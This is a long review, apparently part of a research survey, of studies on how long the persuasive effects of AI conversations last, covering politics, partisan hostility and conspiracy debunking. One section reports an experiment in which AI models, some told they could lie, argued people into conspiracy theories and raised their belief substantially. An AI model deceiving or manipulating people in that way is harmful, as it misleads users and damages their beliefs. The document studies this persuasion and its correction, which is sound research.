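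For a long time, other researchers could rarely reproduce the effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes an earlier series of seven tests with 656 people, none of which found that persuasion grew over time. In these tests, the effect of a message faded less when it came from a distrusted source than when the same message came from a trusted one. Psychologists call this a relative sleeper effect, and use the term absolute sleeper effect only when persuasion increases over time.

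Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments to find out when an absolute sleeper effect occurs, and found that the timing of the discounting cue mattered. In the first 16 experiments, five of 26 tests showed a significant increase in agreement, and people saw the cue after the message in four of those five tests. These experiments presented dozens of short messages on a computer in about an hour, so the delay was only a number of screens. The last experiment covered six weeks and used one long message against a four-day working week. Agreement rose when people read the disclaimer after the message, but not when they read it first.

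Pratkanis and colleagues explained the sleeper effect by treating the message and the cue to discount it, such as a warning, as two communications that push in opposite directions and fade at different speeds. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 10 points and loses half its effect every six weeks, while a warning after it shifts opinion back by 10 points and loses half its effect every week. At first, the two cancel out and nobody seems persuaded. After two weeks the net effect is about 5 points, and after twelve weeks it has fallen to 2.5. Whether researchers find a sleeper effect could therefore depend on when they follow up.

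In their analysis of 72 data sets, Kumkale and Albarracín compared how agreement changed between the first and the later measurement, which came 18 days after the message on average:

| What people received | Average change in agreement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Message with a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

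People who had received no message changed by as much as those in the third row, so on average the increase there was drift and the sleeper effect was only relative. An absolute sleeper effect appeared only when the cue came after the message and people were willing and able to think about the arguments, for example because the subject affected them directly or they already knew a lot about it. Agreement then rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, which was about 0.17 more than in the groups without a message. When the cue came first, agreement did not rise, whatever people's motivation or knowledge.

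The increase was also larger when the cue had cancelled most of the message's effect at the start. Kumkale and Albarracín acknowledge that part of this is close to a statistical necessity, because both quantities include the first measurement. The experiments were small, with a median of 27 people in the groups given a discounting cue, and most participants were university students. Explicit statements that the message was wrong produced a clear increase (0.22), while untrustworthy sources produced hardly any (0.02). But the explicit statements always came at the end, so the effects of cue type and timing are difficult to separate.

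### Warnings about a chatbot's bias

In a sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reason for discounting it. AI persuasion could have this effect only if people had such a reason, and knowing that an AI wrote the message does not seem to be enough. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 95 percent of the people who saw a label naming AI as the author believed the label, yet their opinions moved about as much as those of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −1.73 to 1.96).

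A warning about political bias does work as a discounting cue. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) showed 2,144 Americans one of four screens before ChatGPT tried to correct a misconception they held about economics. One group saw no information, and another read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group read this too, plus facts about the political donations or statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

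Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The general warning made no clear difference. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 22.1 percent with the strongest warning.

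The warning may have removed more than 28 percent of the conversation's effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who agreed with the misconception at least moderately, and had no control group without a persuasive conversation, so part of the 1.20-point change would probably have happened anyway. If that part was 0.2 points, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34 percent.

The forgetting explanation predicts that, over the following month, people who read the warning will retain a larger share of their initial opinion change than people who didn't. If a third of the 1.20-point change remains in the group without a warning, that group will still show a change of 0.40 points. The warned group should also show 0.40 if its members have stopped thinking about the warning and remember the arguments equally well, so its retention would be 47 percent instead of 33. If the warning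 still matters as much as before, the warned group should show 0.29. The difference between the groups shrinks in both cases, from 0.34 to either zero or 0.11, so a follow-up would have to compare retention, not just check whether the groups had moved closer together. An absolute sleeper effect would require the warned group to end up more than 0.86 points below where it started.

That seems unlikely, given the earlier experiments. The warning came before the conversation, and Kumkale and Albarracín found no increase with that order. The warning also left most of the persuasion in place, so there was little suppressed effect to recover. Another reason is that, in the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. If they came up with objections while arguing, they may keep them after forgetting why they were suspicious, so the warning's effect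 could last.

Nobody seems to have tested any of this with an AI persuader. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not survey participants again, and at the end of the session they told them that research on AI bias was inconclusive, which would have weakened the warning before any follow-up. A proper test would give some participants the warning before the conversation and others the same warning afterwards, and would not tell them the research was inconclusive until after the last survey.

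## Follow-up studies of AI conversations about politics

Most experiments on AI persuasion end on the day of the conversation. In a handful, researchers surveyed the same people again between one week and ten months later. Most of the effect had usually disappeared by then, but a small part was still detectable in the longest follow-up.

### After about a month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with participants in the first of their three experiments one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36 percent of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42 percent, both clearly different from zero. GPT-4o's immediate effect in that experiment was 9 to 10 percentage points, depending on which figure in the paper is used, so about 4 points probably remained.

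The researchers treated this follow-up as a preliminary check that AI conversations can change attitudes for longer than a day. They mostly studied their main questions, about model size, training and prompting, in the later experiments. There, they estimated that a model combining every method that had raised persuasion would move people by about 16 percentage points on average. The follow-up covered only the first experiment, so it can't show whether an effect of that size would last as well as GPT-4o's.

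Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recontacted participants in their US election experiment after 41 days on average, and 84 percent answered. Each participant had exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI focused on a policy issue or personal quality that the participant had named as most important. Just after the conversation, the two groups differed by about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale of candidate preference.

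The headline result that about a third of the initial effect remained comes from the persistence coefficient, which can be well above zero even when none of the effect has lasted. Comparing the groups directly gives 26 percent, or about 0.8 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero even with 1,936 people.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) repeat the figure of one third and argue that it counts against the suspicion that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. They were also the two referees who had told the journal they were not comfortable fully evaluating the modelling. They do not mention this reservation in the commentary, or that the direct comparison found no significant difference in candidate preference.

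### Kidney markets and free trade

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed up with the same people three times. The 632 American participants rated the idea of a legal market in kidneys on a scale from 1 to 9. Most then talked with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which argued for such a market in one of four ways: by appealing to the good of society, to moral duties or to emotions, or by telling stories. Participants replied three times, and the exchange took about four minutes.

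The control group in the thesis spent a similar amount of time writing a paragraph about their own views on kidney markets. Their average rating barely changed, while the AI groups' average rose by about 0.57 points just after the conversation, equivalent to 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

Sheen surveyed participants again after one week (79 percent answered), seven weeks (71 percent) and eighteen weeks (55 percent). After one week, attitudes had still changed significantly more in the AI groups than in the control group. After seven and eighteen weeks, the difference was no longer significant.

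The thesis concludes that the change persisted at eighteen weeks. Average support in the AI groups had risen significantly, from 3.95 to 4.27, while the control group's average had hardly moved (3.61 to 3.57). But a significant change in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ, especially with only 85 people left in the control group. Comparing the groups directly gives a difference of 0.36 points (p = .15), or 4.5 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. The test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to 11 pp. That range includes both zero and the immediate effect of about 7 pp, so the effect may have lasted in full or disappeared.

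A test found no sign that the conditions in Sheen changed support by different amounts (p = .77), although Sheen reports that only stories still had a significant effect after seven weeks. By then, support had risen from the starting point by 0.22 standard deviations among people who heard stories, 0.19 among those who heard about the good of society, 0.18 with emotional appeals and 0.14 with moral duties. The rise for stories just passed the threshold for significance (p = .045), and the others just missed it.

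In a second experiment, 867 people considered either kidney markets or free trade. This time GPT-4o explained why the participant's own party supported the policy, or why the opposing party was against it. Sheen expected opinions on free trade to shift less because they would already be firmer, but found no clear difference between the topics. One week later, 678 people (78 percent) returned. The AI groups' advantage over the control group had fallen from 0.36 to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant (p = .10).

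Both figures are the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. That standard deviation grows with time because people's answers change for many reasons. In the first experiment, it rose from about 1.5 points on the day of the conversation to about 2.1 at eighteen weeks. An effect measured in standard deviations therefore seems to fade faster than the same effect measured in points.

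### Memory of the conversation and attention to news

If persuasion fades because people forget the arguments, those who remember the conversation should keep more of their new opinion. If it fades because they hear the other side, those who follow the news closely should keep less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues collected data that bear on why persuasion fades, as did Sheen.

In the US election follow-up, participants described what they remembered of the conversation and rated how much attention they had paid to news about the candidates in the past month. GPT-4o classified each description by whether the person recalled anything at all. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues then tested whether the persistence coefficient varied with recall or attention.

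Neither recall nor attention to news clearly mattered for candidate preference. The coefficient was 0.17 higher among people who recalled something, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.40. A difference of 0.17 would be large compared with the overall coefficient of 0.34, but the data are compatible with anything from no role for memory to a very large one. The coefficient was 0.003 lower for each extra point of attention to news on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.15 lower for someone 50 points more attentive. A difference in this direction would be expected if exposure to the other side mattered, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = .164).

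Only one of the ten tests, which covered two possible influences on five outcomes, was significant. Harris supporters who followed the news closely kept slightly more of their increased intention to vote. One significant result in ten tests could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear difference by recall would have been hard to interpret, because someone with a good memory may also remember her first survey answers and try to be consistent. Her later rating would then resemble her earlier ones whether or not the conversation had affected her, which could raise the coefficient.

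Sheen measured memory in more detail. One week after the second experiment, participants rated how vividly they remembered the conversation and wrote down one of its arguments, which the researchers scored for accuracy. People with more vivid memories had moved slightly further towards the chatbot's position (a correlation of 0.12), but accuracy was not correlated with opinion change (−0.01). This is some evidence against the idea that people keep an opinion only as long as they can recall the reasons for it. It fits better with Lodge, McGraw and Stroh's account, in which people update an overall evaluation and then forget what changed it. However, the correlation with vividness accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in opinion change, and people may remember a conversation more vividly because it changed their mind.

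### After five to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first reported their experiments in June 2026 and revised the paper after surveying participants again in September.

Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

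The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific workers, who could earn only a £10 bonus. They also included the winners of a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had eight hours of paid preparation on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

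In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 people in these experiments (about 69 percent) again rated the policies they had discussed, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of talking with a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. The earlier and later figures cover the same conversations.

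About 14 percent of the AI's effect therefore remained. Treating the immediate effect as exact gives a range of 3 to 26 percent, based on the confidence interval for the later effect.

The comparison between AI and human persuaders is firmer evidence that some effect lasted. People who had talked with an AI were still 1.5 percentage points closer to its position than people who had talked with a human (0.5 to 2.4). This interval is narrower than the one for the comparison with the control group, partly because the control group was small. The first two experiments included 1,547 neutral conversations and 6,489 with an AI at full speed. Everyone in the comparison between AI and human persuaders had a persuasive conversation with an unidentified partner, so a lingering wish to please the researchers should have affected both groups about equally.

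Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human persuaders'. The AI's messages were long and arrived almost instantly, which may have left people less opportunity for the careful thought that Petty and Cacioppo considered necessary for lasting change. They found no sign of faster fading, but their results are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion.

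The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publish a plan for it in advance. But they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects, which left them less freedom to choose a favourable analysis.

Nearly a third of participants did not return. Return rates were similar in the AI and human conditions, and AI remained more persuasive than people in analyses that reweighted the sample or put bounds on the effect of dropout. If everyone who stayed away had gone back to their original opinion, AI's average effect relative to the control group would be roughly 1.3 pp instead of 1.9. For that effect to be zero, the conversation would have to have moved those people about 4 pp in the opposite direction, which seems unlikely.

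Participants could also take part more than once, and averaged about four conversations each. Some discussed the same policy again in a later experiment. Random assignment should have made these repeats about equally common in the persuasion and control groups, but they could still have narrowed the difference in opinion between the groups, because people the AI has already persuaded have less room to change their opinion further. The remaining effect of a single conversation may therefore be a little larger than 1.9 pp.

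In a fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or a neutral chatbot (the control group), and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, the AI group gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and the canvasser group gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither effect was detectable by then. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvasser group (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 pence in the first round.

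That interval is still consistent with up to a third of the original lead remaining. A second donation also doesn't directly measure lasting opinion, since a participant may think as highly of the charity as before but feel that she has already given. The charity keeps the money donated on the first day even if donors are less willing to give later.

### Feelings towards political opponents

Some researchers have used chatbots to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties, without trying to persuade anyone to support a policy. Two studies from 2026 included a follow-up.

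Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had Democrats talk for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. In one experiment, Democrats who had talked to the Republican chatbot then rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in the control group. This was probably because many Democrats overestimated how strongly Republicans oppose environmental measures, and the chatbot, though more extreme than real Republicans, was less extreme than those Democrats had imagined.

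To find out whether the warmth lasted, Lira Luttges and colleagues ran another experiment with 1,104 Democrats. The difference between the groups fell from 0.46 standard deviations just after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, which was not significant. Combining both experiments gives a small but significant difference of 0.12 standard deviations at one week (p = .02), with most of it among the strongest partisans. The earlier experiment must therefore have found a considerably larger effect at one week, roughly 0.2 if each experiment counts in proportion to its size.

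Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether people become less hostile when a chatbot defies their expectations of a party. Each of 1,983 Americans wrote down their opinion on an issue they chose. GPT-4.1 then posed as a supporter of either their own party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. At least four weeks later, 82 percent completed another survey, which the researchers presented as an unrelated study. This gave participants little reason to repeat answers they thought the researchers wanted.

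Talking with an opponent who agreed with participants narrowed the gap in their warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points, from 47.5 points beforehand. It also reduced the distance they perceived between the opposing party's position and their own by 11.3 points. Participants' own positions on the issue hardly changed. Neither effect was statistically significant at the follow-up.

Part of the effect on the warmth gap could have lasted without the follow-up detecting it. The margin of error was about 1.7 points either way just after the conversation, and probably about 2 at the follow-up, which had fewer people. A third of the original effect would be 1.8 points. For beliefs about where the opposing party stands, a third of the effect would be nearly 4 points, which a survey of this size should usually detect, so most of that larger effect probably did disappear.

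One effect clearly remained. People who had talked with a member of their own party who disagreed with them saw their party as further from their own position. The difference was 5.4 points just after the conversation and 3.9 at the follow-up (1.9 to 5.8). Beliefs about the opposing party changed by twice as much, but that change faded, so the effect did not last simply because it involved a belief rather than a feeling. Perhaps participants were reminded over a month of ordinary politics that their opponents usually disagree with them, but saw nothing to contradict their discovery that some of their allies do too.

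Kim and colleagues had no neutral control group, so all these effects are relative to a conversation with a member of the participant's own party who agreed with them. That conversation might itself make people feel closer to their own party for a while. If so, some of the differences could have shrunk because this feeling wore off, rather than because the other groups returned to their old views.

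### The results together

In this table, an asterisk marks a follow-up result that the study could not distinguish from zero, and SD stands for standard deviations.

| Study and outcome | Interval | Returned | Just after | At follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues: policy attitudes | 1 month | – | 9 to 10 pp | about 4 pp | 36 to 42% |
| Lin, Czarnek and colleagues: candidate preference | 41 days | 84% | about 3 pp | about 0.8 pp* | 26% |
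| Sheen: kidney markets | 18 weeks | 55% | about 7 pp | about 4.5 pp* | unclear |
| Sheen: kidney markets and free trade | 1 week | 78% | 0.36 SD | 0.13 SD* | about a third |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues: policy attitudes, AI | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp* | 5% |
| The same, AI's lead over canvassers in donations | 4.5 months | – | 14.7p | 1.4p* | about 10% |
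| Lira Luttges and colleagues: warmth towards opponents | 1 week | – | 0.46 SD | 0.05 SD* | about 10% |
| Kim and colleagues: gap in warmth between parties | over 4 weeks | 82% | −5.3 points | not significant* | – |
| Kim and colleagues: perceived distance from own party | over 4 weeks | 82% | 5.4 points | 3.9 points | 73% |

Differences between rows are only suggestive, because the studies differ in almost every respect. More than a third of the effect remained one month after people talked about a British policy, whereas Democrats' added warmth towards Republicans had mostly gone within a week. Feelings about opponents may return to their earlier level faster than opinions about policy do. The difference could equally reflect the country, the chatbot's instructions (to persuade in one case, to play a typical Republican in the other), or the constant reminders American partisans get of why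 they dislike each other. No study in the table randomly assigned people to discuss either a policy or their political opponents and then followed everyone for the same length of time.

The studies also have different starting points. If an initial effect includes a lot of politeness, or a brief rise in attention to one side's arguments, a larger share of it will fade in the first days, even if the underlying opinions are equally durable. Depending on the study, control groups chatted about neutral subjects, wrote about the policy itself, or heard arguments for the other candidate. Follow-up samples range from about half the original participants to more than four fifths.

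### Fast loss, then slow loss

With those cautions, the two large British studies can be combined to ask what shape the decay takes. The simplest possibility is that persuasion fades at a steady rate, losing the same proportion of what is left every month. If about 40 percent remains after one month, the loss is 60 percent a month, and after ten months the remainder would be:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

That is 0.01 percent, or about a thousandth of a point from an initial 12.9 pp. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found 14 percent.

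Some of their participants had waited only five months, but this makes little difference. At the same rate, 1 percent would remain after five months, so a mix of people at five and ten months would still be far below 14 percent, and also below 3 percent, the lowest value the confidence interval allows.

If the effect in the 2026 study faded at a steady rate to 14 percent of its original size after ten months, it lost about 18 percent of what remained each month. That would leave 82 percent after the first month, or between 71 and 87 percent allowing for the confidence interval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that about half that much remained after a month in the 2025 study. So the effect seems to fade quickly at first and slowly later, unless about twice as much of it survived the first month in 2026 as in 2025. This is possible, because the AI models were newer, the conversations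 longer and the policies different, but nobody surveyed the 2026 participants after a month.

Sheen's kidney-market experiment, which surveyed the same group repeatedly, shows a similar pattern. The difference from the control group was 0.42 standard deviations on the first day, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and about 0.18 after eighteen weeks. (The thesis gives 0.13 at eighteen weeks, but its test statistic and group sizes imply 0.18.) Most of the decline came in the first seven weeks, though the later figures are too imprecise to prove that it then stopped.

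Several curves would fit the British results. In one, 14 percent of the effect is permanent and the rest shrinks by 70 percent a month:

share left after t months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3ᵗ

This gives 40 percent after one month and 14 percent after ten, and it stays at 14 percent for ever. In another, the effect never stops fading but does so more and more slowly:

share left after t months = 0.4 × t⁻⁰·⁴⁶ (from the first month on)

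This curve also predicts that 40 percent of the initial effect remains after one month and 14 percent after ten, but it falls to 10 percent after twenty. The two curves also differ at five months, when they predict 14 and 19 percent. For an initial effect of 12.9 percentage points, those are effects of 1.8 and 2.5 points, and the difference between them is smaller than the margin of error in the largest follow-up so far. It is therefore still unclear whether any of the effect is permanent.

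The average shift in opinion can fade quickly and then slowly even if no individual's does. Suppose the conversation moves everyone by 12.9 pp, after which a fifth of people lose 3.5 percent of their remaining shift each month and the rest lose 74 percent. Each person's shift fades at a steady rate, but the average is again 40 percent of its original size after one month and 14 percent after ten. By then, one person in five would still be about 9 pp from their original opinion, and the others would have returned to theirs.

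## Factual and conspiracy beliefs

The follow-ups described so far mostly concern attitudes, and factual beliefs may behave differently. The best-known evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. In one study, nearly all of the fall in belief after an AI conversation remained two months later. Conversations about British policy, by contrast, lost more than half their effect within a month.

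### Two months after a debunking conversation

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each account in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50. The researchers randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their theory. The model was given each participant's stated reasons, so it could respond to them directly. These conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The other participants talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats make better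 companions than dogs.

In the first of two studies, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more after the debunking conversation than after the control conversation (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27 percent of the debunking group ended with belief below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points.

Only the first study had follow-ups, at ten days and two months. Average belief changed by 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31) between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey. That interval is narrow compared with the effect of 16.8 points. However, the description of the statistical model does not make clear whether the 0.03 figure covers only the debunking group or both groups together. If it covers both, it would be poor evidence that the effect lasted.

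Two other results are easier to interpret. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that the 14 percent who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points, or 76 percent of the immediate effect. They also asked participants about 15 popular conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories that participants had accepted at the start, excluding the one they discussed, fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and 3.3 points after a neutral one. Some fall in the control group would be expected because the analysis selected theories with high first ratings, which tend to be lower when measured again. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points on the first day and 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4) two months later, so about 88 percent of it remained.

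These figures predate a correction. *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and a code error during merging had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first study now has 748 participants instead of 774, and the archive's summary still reports a reduction in conspiracy belief of about 20 percent that remained after two months.

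The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article does not mention a follow-up survey in either experiment, so they are better evidence that belief falls immediately than that the fall lasts. The two-month result comes from one sample of about 750 people.

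### Carry-over to later events

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on theories only days old. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points relative to a neutral chat, roughly half as much as in the 2024 studies. After the Trump shooting, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution. More evidence was available in the Kirk case, though still less than for most older theories.

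Both experiments had a follow-up, but it asked about different events, so neither shows how much of the change in the original belief lasted. Two months after the Trump experiment, police had charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump, and 58 percent of the original believers answered a survey about this second incident. Among people who had received the debunking conversation, the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people were about half as high as in the control groups (odds ratio 0.48, 0.29 to 0.78).

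The preregistered Kirk follow-up was less encouraging. About a month after the conversations, 872 people answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Conspiracy beliefs about the shooting were 0.5 points lower in the debunking group (−3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but when the researchers reweighted for dropout, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They note that 3.3 is close to the 2.46-point fall in general conspiracy belief that the 2024 study found after two months. The similarity means little, because the 2024 figure is a change from people's own starting level and the 3.3 is a difference between groups.

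Costello, Rabb and colleagues also calculated persistence coefficients, and these came out clearly positive, at 12 percent for the church shooting and 19 percent for the other theories. For the church shooting, then, comparing the groups shows no effect and the regression shows a significant one. The earlier algebra explains how that can happen without any persuasion. If each extra point of real belief in the first theory goes with λ extra points of belief in the second, measurement error alone gives:

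slope = λ ÷ (2 + s²)

With λ = 0.3 and a reliability of 0.80 (s² = 0.25), the slope is 0.13. It would also be the same in every group, since people in the control group, who chat about cats and dogs, make errors with the slider too. The coefficients indeed did not differ clearly between the debunking and control groups. Costello, Rabb and colleagues expected this for a different reason. They argue that a change in belief should partly last whatever caused it, but they call the persistence results only suggestive.

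### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it, and in most versions its instructions allowed it to lie. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

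| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince.

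There was no neutral control group. Random assignment supports treating the total gap between the two directions (25.7 points in the first row) as causal, but splitting it into a rise and a fall assumes that beliefs would not have changed otherwise. That assumption is reasonable over a few minutes, and beliefs in the control groups of earlier experiments hardly changed.

After the second rating, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

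All these ratings come from a single session. Because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, the experiments cannot show how long an uncorrected belief would last, and a later survey could only test whether the correction holds. It may not hold, since Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement with a persuasive message can rise again when, as here, people are told outright afterward that the message was wrong. However, most of the discounting cues they studied were brief. A conversation that rebuts each false claim also supplies counterarguments, which may last as long as the arguments they answer.

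### Vaccines and climate change

Vaccine researchers have followed people for longer, but their study designs make it hard to estimate how much of an effect lasts. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* describes a randomised trial of 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong that measured attitudes again after three and six months. One group used an AI assistant for five weeks, while the other received messages with links to government websites. The assistant combined a chatbot with five educational modules, so a lasting difference between the groups could not be credited to conversation alone. The groups, of 91 and 86 people, were also too small to reliably detect a difference much below 0.4 standard deviations, and any persuasive effect left after six months could easily be smaller than that.

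*Efficacy, Usability, and Acceptability of a Chatbot for Promoting COVID-19 Vaccination*, a pilot study, looked at whether young adults got vaccinated after using a chatbot for an average of about an hour over one week. Four months later, 18 of the 22 previously unvaccinated participants replied, and all 18 said they had since had at least one dose. Of the 19 booster-hesitant participants who replied, seven said they had had a booster. The study had no control group, and during a pandemic many of these people might have got vaccinated anyway.

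Rand, Pennycook and Costello, in *Human-AI dialogue research*, list further papers that extend their approach to climate scepticism and to parents' concerns about HPV vaccination. Climate change would be a useful subject for a long follow-up. After a single conversation, researchers could ask the same people a factual question, whether human activity is warming the planet, and a policy question, whether they support a carbon tax. If the change in the first answer lasted longer than the change in the second, the sample, the AI model and the length of the interval could not explain the difference.

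### Why debunking might last longer

The 2024 study's retention figures of 76 and 88 percent come from comparing the two groups, not from persistence coefficients. The 14 percent that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found for policy attitudes after five to ten months also comes from a comparison between groups, so the choice of estimator does not explain the high retention in the 2024 study.

A different outcome scale is a more serious candidate explanation, because participants rated a sentence built from their own account. According to PsyPost, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz's meta-analysis of 273 effect sizes, found larger effects when the arguments directly addressed the beliefs that the questionnaire measured. A close match could therefore make the immediate effect larger. It would not obviously make the effect last, since both surveys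 used the same sentence, and retention was just as high for the fixed list of theories that the AI had not discussed.

To test whether people had only conceded that one piece of their evidence was wrong, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, left that evidence out of the sentence participants rated. The immediate effect was much the same.

*Just the Facts* also tested whether facts are responsible for changing people's minds. In two experiments with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained persuasive when they told participants that it wanted to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Its effect dropped substantially only when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. *AI reduces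 conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, also suggests that the facts matter, because they worked even when they weren't attributed to an AI.

This is good evidence about why belief initially falls, but much weaker evidence about why the fall lasts, because *Just the Facts* compared these versions only immediately after the conversations. Facts were also central to the policy conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied. They instructed their AI persuaders to supply information, yet most of the effect later disappeared.

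Facts may affect opinion differently when they support a policy than when they rebut a conspiracy theory. In Zaller's model, an argument for a tax adds a consideration, which then competes with all the others for attention. A rebuttal can remove one. Suppose someone has eight reasons to believe a conspiracy theory and two to doubt it, which puts her at 80 out of 100. If the AI convinces her that four of the eight are false, she has four reasons to believe and two to doubt, which puts her at 67. She can forget the AI's arguments and stay there, as long as the discredited reasons no longer persuade her. This explanation would fit the 2024 result, but nobody seems to have tested it. It also can't hold for all factual beliefs, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people's corrected beliefs about the opposing party had largely reverted after a month.

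The high retention on undiscussed theories does not show that people had learned to judge evidence better. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) concluded that such conversations do not produce a lasting improvement in that skill.

The last possible explanation for why the effect persists is that people hear few opposing arguments afterwards. A voter in an American election campaign hears them every day, while someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked may not hear about it again for months. Some of the theories in the 2024 research were still in public dispute, including fraud in the 2020 presidential election, where belief immediately fell by 10.6 points, and COVID-19, where it immediately fell by 11.8. Comparing retention between such theories and old ones would test this explanation, but with about 750 people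 spread over a dozen kinds of theory, the estimates would be rough.

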